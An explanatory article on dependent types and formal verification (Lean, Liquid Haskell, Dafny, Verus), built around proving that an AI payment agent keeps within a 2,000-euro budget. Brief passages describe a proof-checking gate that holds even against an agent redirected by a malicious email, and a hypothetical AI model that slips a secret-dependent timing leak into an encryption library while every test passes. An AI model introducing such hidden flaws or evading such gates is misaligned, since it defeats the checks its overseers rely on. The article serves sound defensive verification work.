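# Dependent Types and Formal Proof for High-Stakes Automated Decisions

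## Background on types, specifications and proofs

A dependent type is a type, in a programming language or a logic, that mentions a value. Most programming languages have a type for lists. A language with dependent types also has a type for lists of length 5, and a programmer can define a type for payments that fit the remaining budget. Such types can express precise properties of a program, and the type checker accepts the program only with a proof that those properties hold. Mathematicians use the same technique to check theorems, and engineers use it for compilers and cryptographic code, where an error could have serious consequences. Some researchers also propose using it to keep AI models that act on people's behalf within fixed limits.

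In a simple case, an automated agent pays bills from an account with a limit of 2,000 euros. An automated agent is an AI model that acts by calling external tools, such as a payment service or an email account. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) builds a longer example around the same sum, in which a family hires a travel agency's agent that may commit at most 2,000 euros to the trip, including fees. Suppose an agent with this limit has already spent 1,400 euros and receives a bill for 590. The bill alone would bring the total to 1,990 euros, but a transfer fee of 15 euros would bring it to 2,005, which is over the limit.

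### Testing and proof

Developers usually check whether payment software respects such a limit by running it on a selection of inputs and checking the results. These tests cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs. If amounts are in whole cents, the total so far and the next bill can each take about 200,000 values, and a fee of up to 20 euros can take about 2,000. That makes some 80 trillion combinations for a single payment. A million tests would cover one in 80 million of them, and the software may still fail on an untested combination, perhaps one where a fee takes the total one cent over the limit.

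The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra slightly overstated the limits of testing when he remarked that it can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* lists two exceptions: a developer can test a function completely if it has finitely many inputs, and any test shows whether the function is correct for the inputs it covers. A single payment falls under the first exception in principle, but the agent makes many payments, and the number of possible sequences soon exceeds what any computer could test.

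A proof covers all the inputs at once. Suppose the software adds the total spent so far, the bill and the largest fee the bank can charge, and pays only if the sum is at most 2,000. The actual fee is no larger than the largest fee, so the new total is no larger than the sum, and therefore at most 2,000. This argument holds for any amounts, but it assumes that the bank never charges more than its stated maximum, that the record of past spending is right, and that nobody else draws on the account in the meantime. If the bank raises its fees without notice, the proof remains valid but the account can still go over the limit. A test against the real bank might catch that, which is one reason people who prove properties of their software still test it.

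### The basic terms

A *type* is a class of values, such as whole numbers, dates or pieces of text, that determines what a program may do with them. A *type checker* reads the program before it runs and rejects misuse, such as adding a date to a sum of money. In most languages it cannot rule out a wrong value of the right type, so it accepts either 50 or 5,000 as a payment because both are numbers.

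Dependent types let a type checker verify relationships between values. In F*, a language from Microsoft Research and the French institute Inria, a programmer can write a function that joins two lists and give it a type that requires the length of the result to equal the sum of the input lengths. The checker accepts the function only if this is proved for every possible pair of lists. The examples in F*'s *A proof-oriented language & verification framework* also show that the proof is removed after checking, so the code that runs is an ordinary list function.

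According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Type Theory* (2016), a rich enough type system can express practically any conceivable property of a program. A type can therefore serve as a *specification*, a formal statement of what a program or action must satisfy. For the account, the specification is that payments and fees together never exceed 2,000 euros. The account's owner surely wants more than that, since an agent that sends 1,900 euros to a fraudster meets the specification, and so does an agent that never pays a bill. To deal with the idle agent, Ciliberto and colleagues include in each contract both clauses that must hold at every instant and a goal, such as three confirmed hotel nights and a visa. The agent must prove it has reached the goal before the agency collects its money.

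Specifications can also be wrong in small ways that are easy to miss. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the proof software Lean, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts the two lines as a well-formed statement, but it counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would discover this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A budget limit that leaves out the fees is worse, because it can be proved and a checker will accept the proof.

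An *invariant* is a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. For example, "the total paid is at most 2,000 euros" holds on the first day, when the total is zero. If each permitted payment keeps it true, it holds after one payment, hence after two, and so on for any number of payments in any order, so nobody has to know the agent's plans in advance. A rule that only caps each payment at 500 euros does not preserve this invariant, since five permitted payments can total 2,500 euros.

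In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Hales reserves the term "formal proof" for a proof that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. This takes so many steps that a computer does the checking. A *proof assistant* is software for this purpose. People or AI models write proofs in it, with help from built-in search programs, and the software checks them.

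The *kernel* does the final check, and designers try to keep it small. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to Lean's version, describes it as the minimum machinery for constructing and checking expressions in Lean's logic. The search programs around it, which Lean's users call tactics, may be large and contain errors. Each tactic must give the kernel a complete proof in Lean's core language, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten the system's soundness, as Lean's reference manual explains. Checking a proof is also usually far easier than finding one. A person can therefore accept a proof from a source they do not trust, including an AI model, as long as they trust the kernel.

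The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what people take it to mean. It includes the kernel, which can fail. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a user found that Lean's kernel would accept a proof of a false statement. The rest of the trusted base depends on what the proof is needed for. According to *Trust*, an online guide for Lean users, someone who only wants to know that a statement about a program is true relies on the logic, the kernel and the computer that runs the kernel. The guide adds that someone who wants to use the program also relies on the compilers that turn it into machine code. The owner of the payment account relies on all of these, and on the specification and the description of the bank, which is where the proof got the figure for the largest fee.

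### From Russell's paradox to Lean

Types entered logic as a way to remove contradictions. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not elements of themselves. This set is an element of itself exactly if it is not, so the set theory of the day was contradictory. In 1903 Russell proposed sorting mathematical objects into types, which, as Hales puts it, makes the paradoxical set a syntax error. Alonzo Church later designed the lambda calculus, a compact notation for functions, for use in logic. Two of his students discovered that the logic was inconsistent, and Church fixed it by adding types that stop a function from applying to itself.

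*Propositions as Types* (Wadler, 2015) traces the link between types and proofs to a coincidence that Haskell Curry noticed in 1934. The type A → B, whose functions turn an A into a B, can be read as the statement "A implies B", and a function of this type exists exactly when the implication is provable. William Howard extended the observation in a manuscript he circulated in 1969 but did not publish until 1980. A proof of "A and B" corresponds to a pair of values, and a proof of "A or B" corresponds to a single value labelled as belonging to either A or B. Simplifying a proof corresponds to running a program. Programming had no counterpart to "for every" and "there exists", so Howard proposed new types for them, now called dependent types. The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn independently arrived at similar ideas in Automath, an early system for checking proofs by computer.

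Under the correspondence, a proof that every permitted payment on the account respects the limit is a function. The function takes a payment and evidence that the payment passed the check, and returns evidence that the new total is at most 2,000 euros. A computer checks the proof by checking the function's type.

In the 1970s the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf built a foundation for mathematics on this correspondence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his theory with a theorem about division: for any whole number n and any positive m, there are a quotient q and a remainder r, smaller than m, with mq + r = n. A proof in Martin-Löf's theory is a program that calculates q and r. Given 17 and 5, it returns 3 and 2, along with evidence that 5 × 3 + 2 = 17 and that 5 is greater than 2. Every program in the theory terminates, which is essential because a program that ran forever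 could have any type and so would count as a proof of anything.

Paulson (2023), in *Propositions as types*, calls the propositions-as-types principle elegant but denies that most proof assistants rest on it. He says that it proved unworkable for actual proofs in the earliest days of Automath and that all the main systems today keep propositions and types distinct. His point holds in part even for Lean, which separates propositions from types of data such as numbers and lists. But Lean still checks a proof by checking its type, so it uses a narrower form of the principle. Isabelle, the proof assistant that Paulson helped to create, does not use dependent types. Dependent types are one of several routes to machine-checked proof, and their particular attraction is that program, specification and proof can share a single language.

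Several dependently typed languages are in use. Rocq's developers trace their system to 1984, when Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet implemented a theory called the Calculus of Constructions at Inria. Christine Paulin extended the theory in 1991. Researchers used the system, then called Coq, to prove the four-colour theorem and to develop CompCert, a C compiler proved correct. Agda, from Gothenburg, stays close to Martin-Löf's theory. Edwin Brady designed Idris for general programming. F* passes much of the proof work to an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides whether certain logical and arithmetical formulas can be true.

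Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Introduction*, he aimed to combine the two approaches by pairing a small kernel that others could reimplement with automation as convenient as an SMT solver's. The current version, Lean 4, appeared in 2023. According to Hales, Lean is now the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, and its library holds nearly 300,000 theorems by more than 700 contributors. He also says that autoformalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematics into formal proofs by AI, became practical in 2026.

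### A rule, a model or a gate

To prove that an automated decision is safe, one must first settle what the proof is about. Sometimes the decision comes from an explicit rule that a programmer wrote, such as paying a bill if the supplier is on the approved list and the total is within the limit. Such a rule specifies exactly what to do for each input. One can prove that it never pays a bill over the limit, and often more, such as that it pays every bill that qualifies. These guarantees apply to the decision itself for every input, but they do not protect against someone adding a false supplier to the list.

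A learned model has no such text. It computes its decisions from many numbers, often billions, which training has adjusted, and none of them stands for the 2,000-euro limit. For small networks, one can sometimes prove that the output stays within bounds for a given range of inputs. A language model that reads invoices poses a more basic problem because nobody has a formal definition of a genuine invoice, so there is no statement to prove. The budget limit is easy to state, but a proof that the model respects it would have to cover every text the model might read. The available evidence is therefore mostly statistical. Ciliberto and colleagues observe that training can make an agent more likely to comply but cannot by itself guarantee compliance.

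One can also prove something about the *gate* rather than the model. The gate is the component between an agent and its tools that lets an action run only after a check succeeds. A simple gate would do the addition itself and refuse any payment that might go over the limit. In the design of Ciliberto and colleagues, the agent must send a proof with every tool call, and a program called the Airlock checks the proof before the call runs. In both designs, the statement to prove concerns only the account, the proposed payment and the bank's fees, all of which have exact descriptions. The guarantee then holds for any agent, including one redirected by a malicious email or working for somebody else's benefit, provided that the agent has no other route to the money and the gate's description of the bank is accurate.

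A gate cannot supply good judgement. Within the 2,000-euro limit, an agent may still pay the wrong bill, or pay the same bill twice, unless the specification excludes it. A specification can cover some subjective requirements indirectly, as the travel contract does. The family wants decent hotels, which no formula defines, so the two parties agree in advance on a model and a prompt that will rate hotels from photos and reviews, and a clause requires a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock can guarantee that every hotel the agent books has that rating, but no proof at the gate can establish that the hotel deserves it, because that depends on the learned model's accuracy.

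## How dependent types state and prove properties of programs

A programmer builds a type such as "payments that fit the remaining budget" from a few standard parts. They are easiest to see in a list whose length is part of its type. Lean needs three lines to define one:

```
inductive Vect (α : Type) : Nat → Type where
  | empty : Vect α 0
  | add   : α → Vect α n → Vect α (n + 1)
```

Here α is the type of the entries, such as bills, and `Nat` is Lean's type of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The empty list has length 0, and adding an entry to a list of length n gives a list of length n + 1. These are the only two ways to make a list of this kind. A list of three bills therefore has the type `Vect Bill 3`. If a program supplies an empty list where it needs three bills, the checker reports a mismatch between 0 and 3, much as it would report text in place of a number.

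Such types help when two lists have to match. Suppose the agent keeps suppliers in one list and amounts in another, and a function pairs them up. Lean's programming guide shows the risk with ordinary lists by pairing the heights of five mountains in Oregon with those of three in Denmark. The function returns three pairs and silently drops the other two heights. For the agent, a dropped entry would be an unpaid bill. The language F# stops with an error instead, but only once the program is running. With lengths in the types, the problem comes up before the program runs:

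```
def zip : Vect α n → Vect β n → Vect (α × β) n
  | .empty,    .empty    => .empty
  | .add x xs, .add y ys => .add (x, y) (zip xs ys)
```

Both inputs have length n, so a program that might pass lists of different lengths does not compile. The function also needs no case for one list running out first. If the first list is empty, n must be 0, and the checker infers that the second list is empty too. The type does not fix the order of the entries, so a faulty version that paired the suppliers with the amounts in reverse would still compile.

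### Dependent functions, dependent pairs and subtypes

A function that makes n copies of an entry has the type `(n : Nat) → α → Vect α n`. The result type depends on n, the number the caller passes in, so this is a *dependent function type*, which logicians write with the Greek letter Π. In general, given a type A and a type B(a) for each a in A, the dependent function type contains the functions that map each a to an element of B(a). If B(a) is the same type for every a, this is an ordinary function type.

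The guide also describes a mistake that this type rules out, in which the copying function adds the entry twice in each round. The faulty function compiles with ordinary lists and returns lists twice as long as they should be. With `Vect`, the checker rejects the extra addition because it produces a list of length k + 1 where the type requires length k.

Sometimes the length of a list isn't known in advance, for instance when a program reads the day's bills from a file. The program can return a pair of type `(n : Nat) × Vect Bill n`, which holds a number and a list of exactly that length. This type is a *dependent pair type*, written with the letter Σ. Its pairs can combine a list of three bills with the number 3, but not with the number 4.

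In a *subtype*, the second half of the pair is a proof instead of data. Lean writes the type of even numbers as `{ n : Nat // n % 2 = 0 }`. Each element of this type is a number paired with a proof that dividing the number by 2 leaves no remainder.

ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a programmer's account of writing a Zstandard decompressor in Lean, uses a subtype to avoid a common error, taking the first byte of an empty array. In C the result is undefined, and many newer languages check for this error while the program runs. The Lean program has a short proof instead. Its function for reading n bytes from a stream has a return type that contains only byte arrays of size n. When the program later takes the first byte of a certain kind of block, the proof shows that this byte exists, because such a block always has a content size of one and the function returned exactly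 that many bytes.

### "For all" and "there exists"

When propositions are types, the dependent function type expresses "for all". A proof that P(x) holds for every x is a function that takes any x and returns a proof of P(x). *If It Compiles, It Is Correct*, LambdaClass's introduction to Lean for engineers, uses the example that every number x is less than x + 1. Applying the proof of this statement to 580 gives a proof that 580 is less than 581.

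A proof that some x satisfies P(x) is a pair of a particular x, called the witness, and a proof that P holds for it. To prove that some number is greater than 0, one can supply 1 and a proof that 1 > 0.

In Lean, a statement of existence looks just like a subtype. A program can use the number in a subtype, but it generally cannot extract the witness from a proof of existence, because Lean restricts the use of proofs to compute data. In Martin-Löf's theory, a proof of "for every x there is a y" can calculate y. The proof of the division theorem, for example, calculates the quotient and remainder. LambdaClass suggests that a compiled proof can do this too, but in Lean, a programmer who wants the quotient at run time has to return it in a subtype or a dependent pair.

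### The budget as a type

Take the payment account again, with 1,400 of its 2,000 euros already spent, and assume that the bank charges a flat fee of 15 euros per payment. A programmer who forgets the fee might write this check:

```
def limit : Nat := 2000
def fee   : Nat := 15

def naiveCheck (spent amount : Nat) : Bool :=
  spent + amount ≤ limit
```

The check compares 1,990 with 2,000 and accepts the bill for 590 euros, although the fee takes the total over the limit. A subtype can include the fee:

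```
def Payment (spent : Nat) : Type :=
  { amount : Nat // spent + amount + fee ≤ limit }

def good : Payment 1400 := ⟨580, by decide⟩
def bad  : Payment 1400 := ⟨590, by decide⟩   -- rejected
```

The angle brackets pair an amount with a proof, and `by decide` tells Lean to find the proof by calculation. For 580 euros, the *proof obligation*, the exact statement that needs a proof, simplifies to 1,995 ≤ 2,000, and Lean accepts the line. For 590 euros, it simplifies to 2,005 ≤ 2,000, which is false and so has no proof. Even a more powerful search program or an AI model could not produce a proof that Lean accepts, unless Lean's logic is inconsistent or its kernel has a bug.

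In practice the amounts arrive while the program is running, so the program has to obtain the proof from a test:

```
def propose (spent amount : Nat) : Option (Payment spent) :=
  if h : spent + amount + fee ≤ limit
  then some ⟨amount, h⟩
  else none
```

If the test succeeds, `h` is a proof that the condition holds, and the function packs it with the amount. If the test fails, the function returns `none`. The function that contacts the bank accepts only values of type `Payment spent`. A tutorial by the Idris Community notes that restricting a function's inputs in this way keeps its output simple but complicates the input types and leaves validation to the callers.

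A correct check in an ordinary language would make the same comparison, but the type also prevents any other part of the program from calling the bank function without a proof. If the programmer put the naive comparison into `propose` by mistake, the program would not compile, because `h` would prove a different statement from the one in the type.

The programmer still has to write the correct condition. The formula `amount ≤ limit - spent - fee` looks equivalent, but subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at 0. With 1,990 euros spent, the right-hand side is 0, so a payment of 0 euros would pass the check and its fee would bring the total to 2,005.

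### Any sequence of payments

A value of type `Payment 1400` is safe only if the agent has in fact spent 1,400 euros. A program could send the same 580 euros twice without updating the record, and the total would reach 2,590. To rule this out, the programmer has to describe how the total changes and prove something about the whole sequence:

```
def step (spent amount : Nat) : Nat :=
  if spent + amount + fee ≤ limit
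  then spent + amount + fee
  else spent

def run (spent : Nat) : List Nat → Nat
  | []             => spent
  | amount :: rest => run (step spent amount) rest
```

The function `step` handles one request by either adding the payment and the fee to the total or refusing the request and leaving the total unchanged. The function `run` works through a list of requests in order. Starting from a total of 1,400 euros with requests for 590, 580 and 10 euros, it refuses the first, pays the second, which brings the total to 1,995, and refuses the third, which would have brought it to 2,020.

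The invariant is that the total never exceeds the limit. Its proof has two parts:

```
theorem step_ok (spent amount : Nat) (h : spent ≤ limit) :
    step spent amount ≤ limit := by
  unfold step; split <;> assumption

theorem run_ok (spent : Nat) (h : spent ≤ limit) :
    (requests : List Nat) → run spent requests ≤ limit
  | []             => h
  | amount :: rest =>
      run_ok (step spent amount) (step_ok spent amount h) rest
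```

The theorem `step_ok` covers a single request. If `step` pays, its test has shown that the new total fits. If it refuses, the total is unchanged, and `h` is a proof that the old total fitted.

The theorem `run_ok` extends this to lists of any length by induction, the step-by-step argument used to prove invariants. In Lean, this argument is a recursive function that returns `h` for the empty list. For a longer list, it handles the first request with `step_ok` and calls itself on the rest. Lean translates this kind of recursion into the type's recursor, a built-in rule used for both calculation and induction.

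The theorem is about `run`, a model of the account. It applies to the real account only if the payment program makes every decision through `step`, records each result and handles one request at a time.

### What the checker does

To check a program, Lean works out the type of each part and compares it with the type the context requires. This comparison can involve calculation because types can contain values. For example, a list of type `Vect Bill (1 + 1)` can be used where a `Vect Bill 2` is required, since 1 + 1 reduces to 2. In the same way, Lean's theorem-proving tutorial proves 2 + 3 = 5 with the single word `rfl`, which makes Lean calculate both sides and check that they are equal.

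Some equalities need a proof because Lean cannot settle them by calculation alone. Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number, so n + 0 reduces to n even when n is unknown. The expression 0 + n does not reduce, so the programmer has to cite a theorem, proved by induction, that it equals n. A type can therefore depend on how a function is written as well as on its results. According to the chapter on pitfalls in Lean's programming guide, the line between interface and implementation begins to break down when functions appear in types. Rewriting a function in an equivalent way can stop code elsewhere from compiling.

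The checker must also make sure that recursive functions terminate, as in Martin-Löf's theory. Otherwise a theorem could cite itself:

```
theorem free_money : 2005 ≤ 2000 := free_money   -- rejected
```

If Lean accepted this line, the agent would have its proof for the payment of 590 euros. Lean allows a function to call itself on a strict part of its input, as `run_ok` does with the rest of the list. Other recursive functions need a proof that some measure decreases with each call.

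Lean automatically searches for a proof that a function terminates, but does not always find one. Lean's reference manual gives two functions that count down to zero and differ only in how they test for it. Both always stop, but Lean accepts one and rejects the other until the programmer supplies a proof. Proving termination sets no time limit, so Lean will accept a function that would take a billion years to finish.

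Some programs, such as a service that waits for bills, are meant to run indefinitely. A programmer can mark the main loop of such a program as `partial`. The kernel then treats the loop as opaque, so the programmer can prove almost nothing about the loop as a whole but can still prove things about what happens to each bill.

Like F*, Lean removes the proofs before the program runs. This is safe because a program cannot in general use a proof to compute data, and because Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as interchangeable. In compiled code, Lean represents an element of a subtype as the bare value, so the payment of 580 euros is stored as the number 580. Only the comparison in `propose` still takes time.

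Ghalayini and Krishnaswami (2023), in *Explicit Refinement Types*, proved a result of this kind for a language in which programmers write proofs in the program text instead of relying on a solver. After the proofs are removed, every program is still an ordinary typed program and has all the properties its original type required. They checked the result in Lean.

Erasure matters when a value leaves the program. If a bank's computer receives the number 580, the number carries no record of what was proved about it, so the computer has to repeat the check or receive a proof separately.

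### Why someone has to supply the proof

Checking a finished proof is mechanical, but no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. One can state "program P stops" in Lean and, if P does stop, prove it by listing its steps. If P never stops, the statement has no proof, assuming that Lean's logic does not prove false statements of this sort. An algorithm that decided which statements have proofs would therefore also decide which programs stop, contradicting Turing's result.

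A computer could still check all possible proofs in order of length. It would eventually find a proof if there is one, but this could take longer than a human lifetime. If there is none, it would search forever, and we could not tell from the search that no proof exists. Lean therefore requires the proof to come with the program.

Complete algorithms exist for some narrower classes of statement, such as linear arithmetic, which covers adding whole numbers, comparing them and multiplying them by constants. The budget condition belongs to this class, and Lean has a tactic called `omega` for it. LambdaClass uses `omega` to prove that programs that add 32-bit numbers in two 16-bit halves, carrying from one half to the other, get the right answer modulo 2³². After a step that fills in the constants, `omega` finds the whole proof. Verifiers based on SMT solvers also depend on statements of this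 kind. No algorithm can decide all statements that multiply unknown whole numbers by each other.

### Kinds of property

The budget theorem states an invariant. When Lean accepted the definition of `run`, it also established that `run` terminates. A version of `step` that refused every request would satisfy both properties.

To exclude that version, one has to prove *functional correctness*, meaning that the program produces the right output. For `step`, this would include a theorem that it pays every request that fits. ImperialViolet gives a larger example, a function that builds the table a Zstandard decompressor uses to decode symbols. The format's standard includes three sample tables for testing, while ImperialViolet's theorem covers every table the function can produce. Each table has the right size and gives each symbol the right number of states, and every step leads to a state that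 exists. For each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there. But the theorem assumes that the function has produced a table, so it does not exclude a function that wrongly rejects valid input.

Other properties concern the *order of operations*. One way to state them is to keep a log of events in the specification. Slides by Lean's developers (2026) include a small test problem in this style, in which a program reads a number, copies it and then does arithmetic that leaves the copy unchanged. The specification requires that the log contain exactly one event, the reading of some number v, and that the copy equal v at the end. For the account, a similar specification could require that each payment in the log come after an approval of the same bill.

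Types can also directly enforce the order of steps. If the bank function required a value of type `Approval bill`, which only the approval function can create, the program could not pay a bill before approval. It could still use the same approval twice, because Lean does not limit how often a program uses a value. A specification over the log can rule this out by allowing only one payment per approval.

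*Information flow* concerns what an observer can learn about a secret. A typical specification requires that two runs differing only in the secret look the same to the observer. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI model rewrites an encryption library and introduces a branch that depends on the secret key. Every test passes, but the program's running time reveals something about the key. A proof could rule out this leak only if the formal model of the program included timing, and an ordinary Lean function does not include it. De Moura therefore argues for specialised languages within Lean for reasoning about such details.

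Amazon already uses Lean proofs for a related property, differential privacy, in a data-analysis service. Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that the results reveal very little about any one person. Mistakes in generating the noise have destroyed this protection in real systems. According to the slides by Lean's developers, the SampCert project proved its noise generators correct in more than 12,000 lines of Lean.

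### The lean-zip theorem

One of the best-known recent theorems about practical software comes from lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. AI agents wrote both the code and the proofs. With shorter names, the main theorem is:

```
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (small : data.size < 2 ^ 30) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

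This is a dependent function type. A function of this type takes data, a compression level and a proof that the data is smaller than 1 GiB (2³⁰ bytes). It returns a proof that compressing and then decompressing the data gives back the original.

The size limit does not come from the compression format. De Moura calls it an artefact of how the AI built its proof and expects that a human engineer would have avoided it. By June 2026, the version in the Lean developers' slides had replaced the fixed limit with a maximum output size that the caller chooses.

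The theorem also does not show that `compress` makes anything smaller or that other programs can read the result, since two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. As separate evidence of compatibility, De Moura reports that the Lean version passed zlib's existing tests. A stronger theorem could establish that the program follows a formal description of the format, but the description itself would have to be right. Senjak (2018) wrote such a description of Deflate, the method at the core of zlib, in the proof assistant then called Coq. No proof could show that it matched the published standard, so Senjak tested it on a standard collection of files.

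The theorem also does not cover damaged or malicious files, because it applies only to data that `compress` has produced. The blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, had an AI model attack lean-zip with more than 105 million runs on automatically generated inputs. The runs exposed no memory errors in the code written in Lean, but a 156-byte ZIP file that listed the size of its contents as several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The module that reads ZIP archives had no theorems, and it tried to reserve memory for the full listed size.

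## Refinement types and automated program verifiers

In Lean, the programmer has to supply a program's proofs, although tactics such as `omega` find many of the easy ones. Refinement types and automated verifiers leave most of this work to an SMT solver. The programmer writes the specification, and the solver either proves that the program meets it, finds values for which the program fails to meet it, or reaches no answer.

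### Refinement types

A refinement type is an ordinary type narrowed by a logical condition. The non-negative whole numbers, for example, are the integers v with 0 ≤ v. Jhala and Vazou (2020), in *Refinement Types*, trace the idea back to at least 1976 and the name to a paper from 1991. Liquid Haskell, a plugin for the programming language Haskell, reads these types from special comments in an otherwise ordinary program. With a flat fee of 15 euros, a payment looks like this:

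```
{-@ pay :: spent:Int
        -> {amount:Int | 0 <= amount && spent + amount + 15 <= 2000}
        -> {total:Int  | total <= 2000} @-}
pay :: Int -> Int -> Int
pay spent amount = spent + amount + 15
```

The type of `amount` depends on the value of `spent`, as the `Payment` type in Lean did, but here the checker turns each call into an implication, so the caller does not pass a proof. The call `pay 1400 590` becomes "if v = 590, then 0 ≤ v and 1,400 + v + 15 ≤ 2,000", which is false, so the checker rejects the call. As in Lean, the program has to test an amount that arrives at run time, and the checker then assumes the result of the test when it checks the code that follows.

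Implications also determine when one type can be used in place of another. A payment that fits after 1,500 euros of spending also fits after 1,400, and the solver can confirm this without help. In Lean, `Payment 1500` and `Payment 1400` are different types, so the programmer has to unpack the amount and prove the new condition.

*An Introduction to Liquid Haskell* (2017) describes refinement types as a restricted version of dependent types. The main restriction is that conditions may not contain "for all" or "there exists". Jhala and Vazou argue that this lets an algorithm settle every resulting question, so whether a program is accepted does not depend on the quirks of a particular solver. F* combines refinements with full dependent types and allows these quantifiers, but loses that guarantee.

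Refinement types are useful even though they are a restricted form of dependent types. *From Safety To Termination And Back* (2014) applied Liquid Haskell to more than 10,000 lines of existing libraries. It proved that functions terminate and access memory safely, and found a subtle Unicode bug in a text library.

*Refinement-Types Driven Development* (Domínguez and Spiwack, 2025) shows that Liquid Haskell relies on any type signature a programmer marks with `assume`, without checking it. If a programmer used `assume` to state wrongly that a bank's library never charges more than 15 euros, Liquid Haskell could accept a program that overspends.

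The other limit concerns the order of operations. Domínguez and Spiwack worked on the part of a compiler that substitutes one expression for another, where two variables with the same name are easy to confuse. When they left out the step that renames a clashing variable, the program gave wrong results but Liquid Haskell reported no error. The omission broke the rule that the program must test each name before adding it to the set of names in use. The conditions could not naturally express this rule, so Domínguez and Spiwack enforced it with an abstract type, whose values only certain functions can create, much like the `Approval` type for bills.

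### Preconditions and postconditions

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for programs in the language Rust. In both, a programmer can give each function a *precondition*, which must hold when the function starts, and a *postcondition*, which must hold when it finishes. According to Wang, Guanciale and colleagues (2025), in *Dissect-and-Restore*, Amazon uses Dafny to verify critical authentication services. Here is a Dafny version of the payment step, with the missing fee from the earlier example:

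```
const limit: nat := 2000
const fee: nat := 15

method Pay(spent: nat, amount: nat) returns (total: nat)
  requires spent <= limit
  ensures  total <= limit
{
  if spent + amount <= limit {        // forgets the fee
    total := spent + amount + fee;
  } else {
    total := spent;
  }
}
```

To check such a method, a verifier must determine which starting states lead to the desired result. In *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, Dijkstra (1975) gave rules for calculating this. He wrote wp(S, R) for the *weakest precondition*, the condition on the starting state that is necessary and sufficient for the program S to terminate in a state where R holds. For an assignment x := E, the weakest precondition is R with every x replaced by E.

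Suppose a payment updates the record with the assignment spent := spent + amount + fee, and the goal is spent ≤ limit. The goal refers to the value of `spent` after the assignment. Replacing it with the right-hand side expresses the goal in terms of the values before:

wp(spent := spent + amount + fee, spent ≤ limit) = (spent + amount + fee ≤ limit)

With 1,400 euros spent and a fee of 15, the amount can be at most 585 euros. A precondition of at most 500 euros would also be safe, but it would exclude some payments that stay within the limit. The weakest precondition excludes only the payments that would exceed the limit.

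For several assignments in a row, we work backwards from the last. The condition for two payments a and b is spent + a + b + 2 × fee ≤ limit, so after 1,400 euros of spending the two payments can total at most 570 euros.

### How a solver finds a counterexample

For the paying branch of `Pay`, the verifier has to show that the precondition and the test together imply the weakest precondition. It sends the solver the two assumptions and the opposite of the conclusion:

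- spent ≤ 2000
- spent + amount ≤ 2000
- spent + amount + 15 > 2000

The solver looks for values that make all three true. One solution is 1,400 and 590, the bill that took the account to 2,005 euros. Any two natural numbers whose sum is from 1,986 to 2,000 also work, so the solver might instead return 0 and 1,986. Either pair is a *counterexample*, a case in which the program breaks its specification.

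If the programmer adds the fee to the test, the second line becomes spent + amount + 15 ≤ 2000, which contradicts the third. The solver reports that the conditions are *unsatisfiable*. Since no values violate the postcondition in this branch, it holds there for every possible payment.

Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Sundance*, walk through a larger query from Verus. A function goes through a list and maintains a number at least as large as every entry so far. To prove that the next step preserves this property, the solver assumes that some entry exceeds the updated number. If the entry came earlier in the list, this contradicts the property before the step. If it is the new entry, it contradicts the update, which made the number at least as large as that entry. One part of the solver splits the problem into cases, while others handle arithmetic, equalities and general statements about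 all entries. The full query is about 6,000 lines long, mostly because Verus adds a large set of standard facts about lists and other data.

### Where the automation runs out

Loops usually need help from the programmer. To process a list of requests, a Dafny program could call a corrected `Pay` repeatedly:

```
var total: nat := 0;
var i: nat := 0;
while i < |requests|
  invariant total <= limit
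{
  total := Pay(total, requests[i]);
  i := i + 1;
}
```

The verifier checks the loop body once, for an arbitrary round, and its only assumption about earlier rounds is the invariant. Without the invariant, it could not show that `total` meets the precondition of `Pay` in the second round. Dijkstra regarded finding the invariant as the part of programming that takes "invention".

An example on the Dafny website calculates whole-number square roots by raising r from 0 until (r + 1)² exceeds N. Dafny cannot verify it until the programmer adds a hint, the invariant r² ≤ N. Many small programs need no such hints. In an experiment described on the same page, Dafny still verified all but 83 of 326 programs after their hints were removed. Those 83 were then used to test AI models that write hints.

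Even a correct invariant may not be enough for a verifier to prove a loop correct. Wang and colleagues describe a loop that adds up a list from left to right, while the specification defines the sum as the first entry plus the sum of the rest. The results are equal, but Dafny cannot prove this on its own because the two calculations group the additions differently. The programmer has to prove it by induction. Wang and colleagues also had to add an assertion that taking the first k + 1 entries and dropping the last of them leaves the first k.

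*Quantifiers* cause a different problem. A solver could apply a statement about all entries of a list in infinitely many ways, so it does so only where it finds an expression that matches a pattern, called a trigger. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (Bai, Hawblitzel and Lattuada, 2025) gives an example in which Verus is given that every entry of a list is even, but cannot prove that the entry at position 3 is even, because the trigger is `is_even(s.index(i))` and the program mentions only `s.index(3)`. With the simpler trigger `s.index(i)`, the proof succeeds.

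Broader triggers and more background facts can also make the solver slower. In four projects, Bai and colleagues gave Verus 49 extra facts about lists, sets and similar data. The proofs then needed 2% to 9% fewer hints. Verification time at least doubled for only about 2% of functions, but the worst slowdown in each project ranged from 3 to 19 times.

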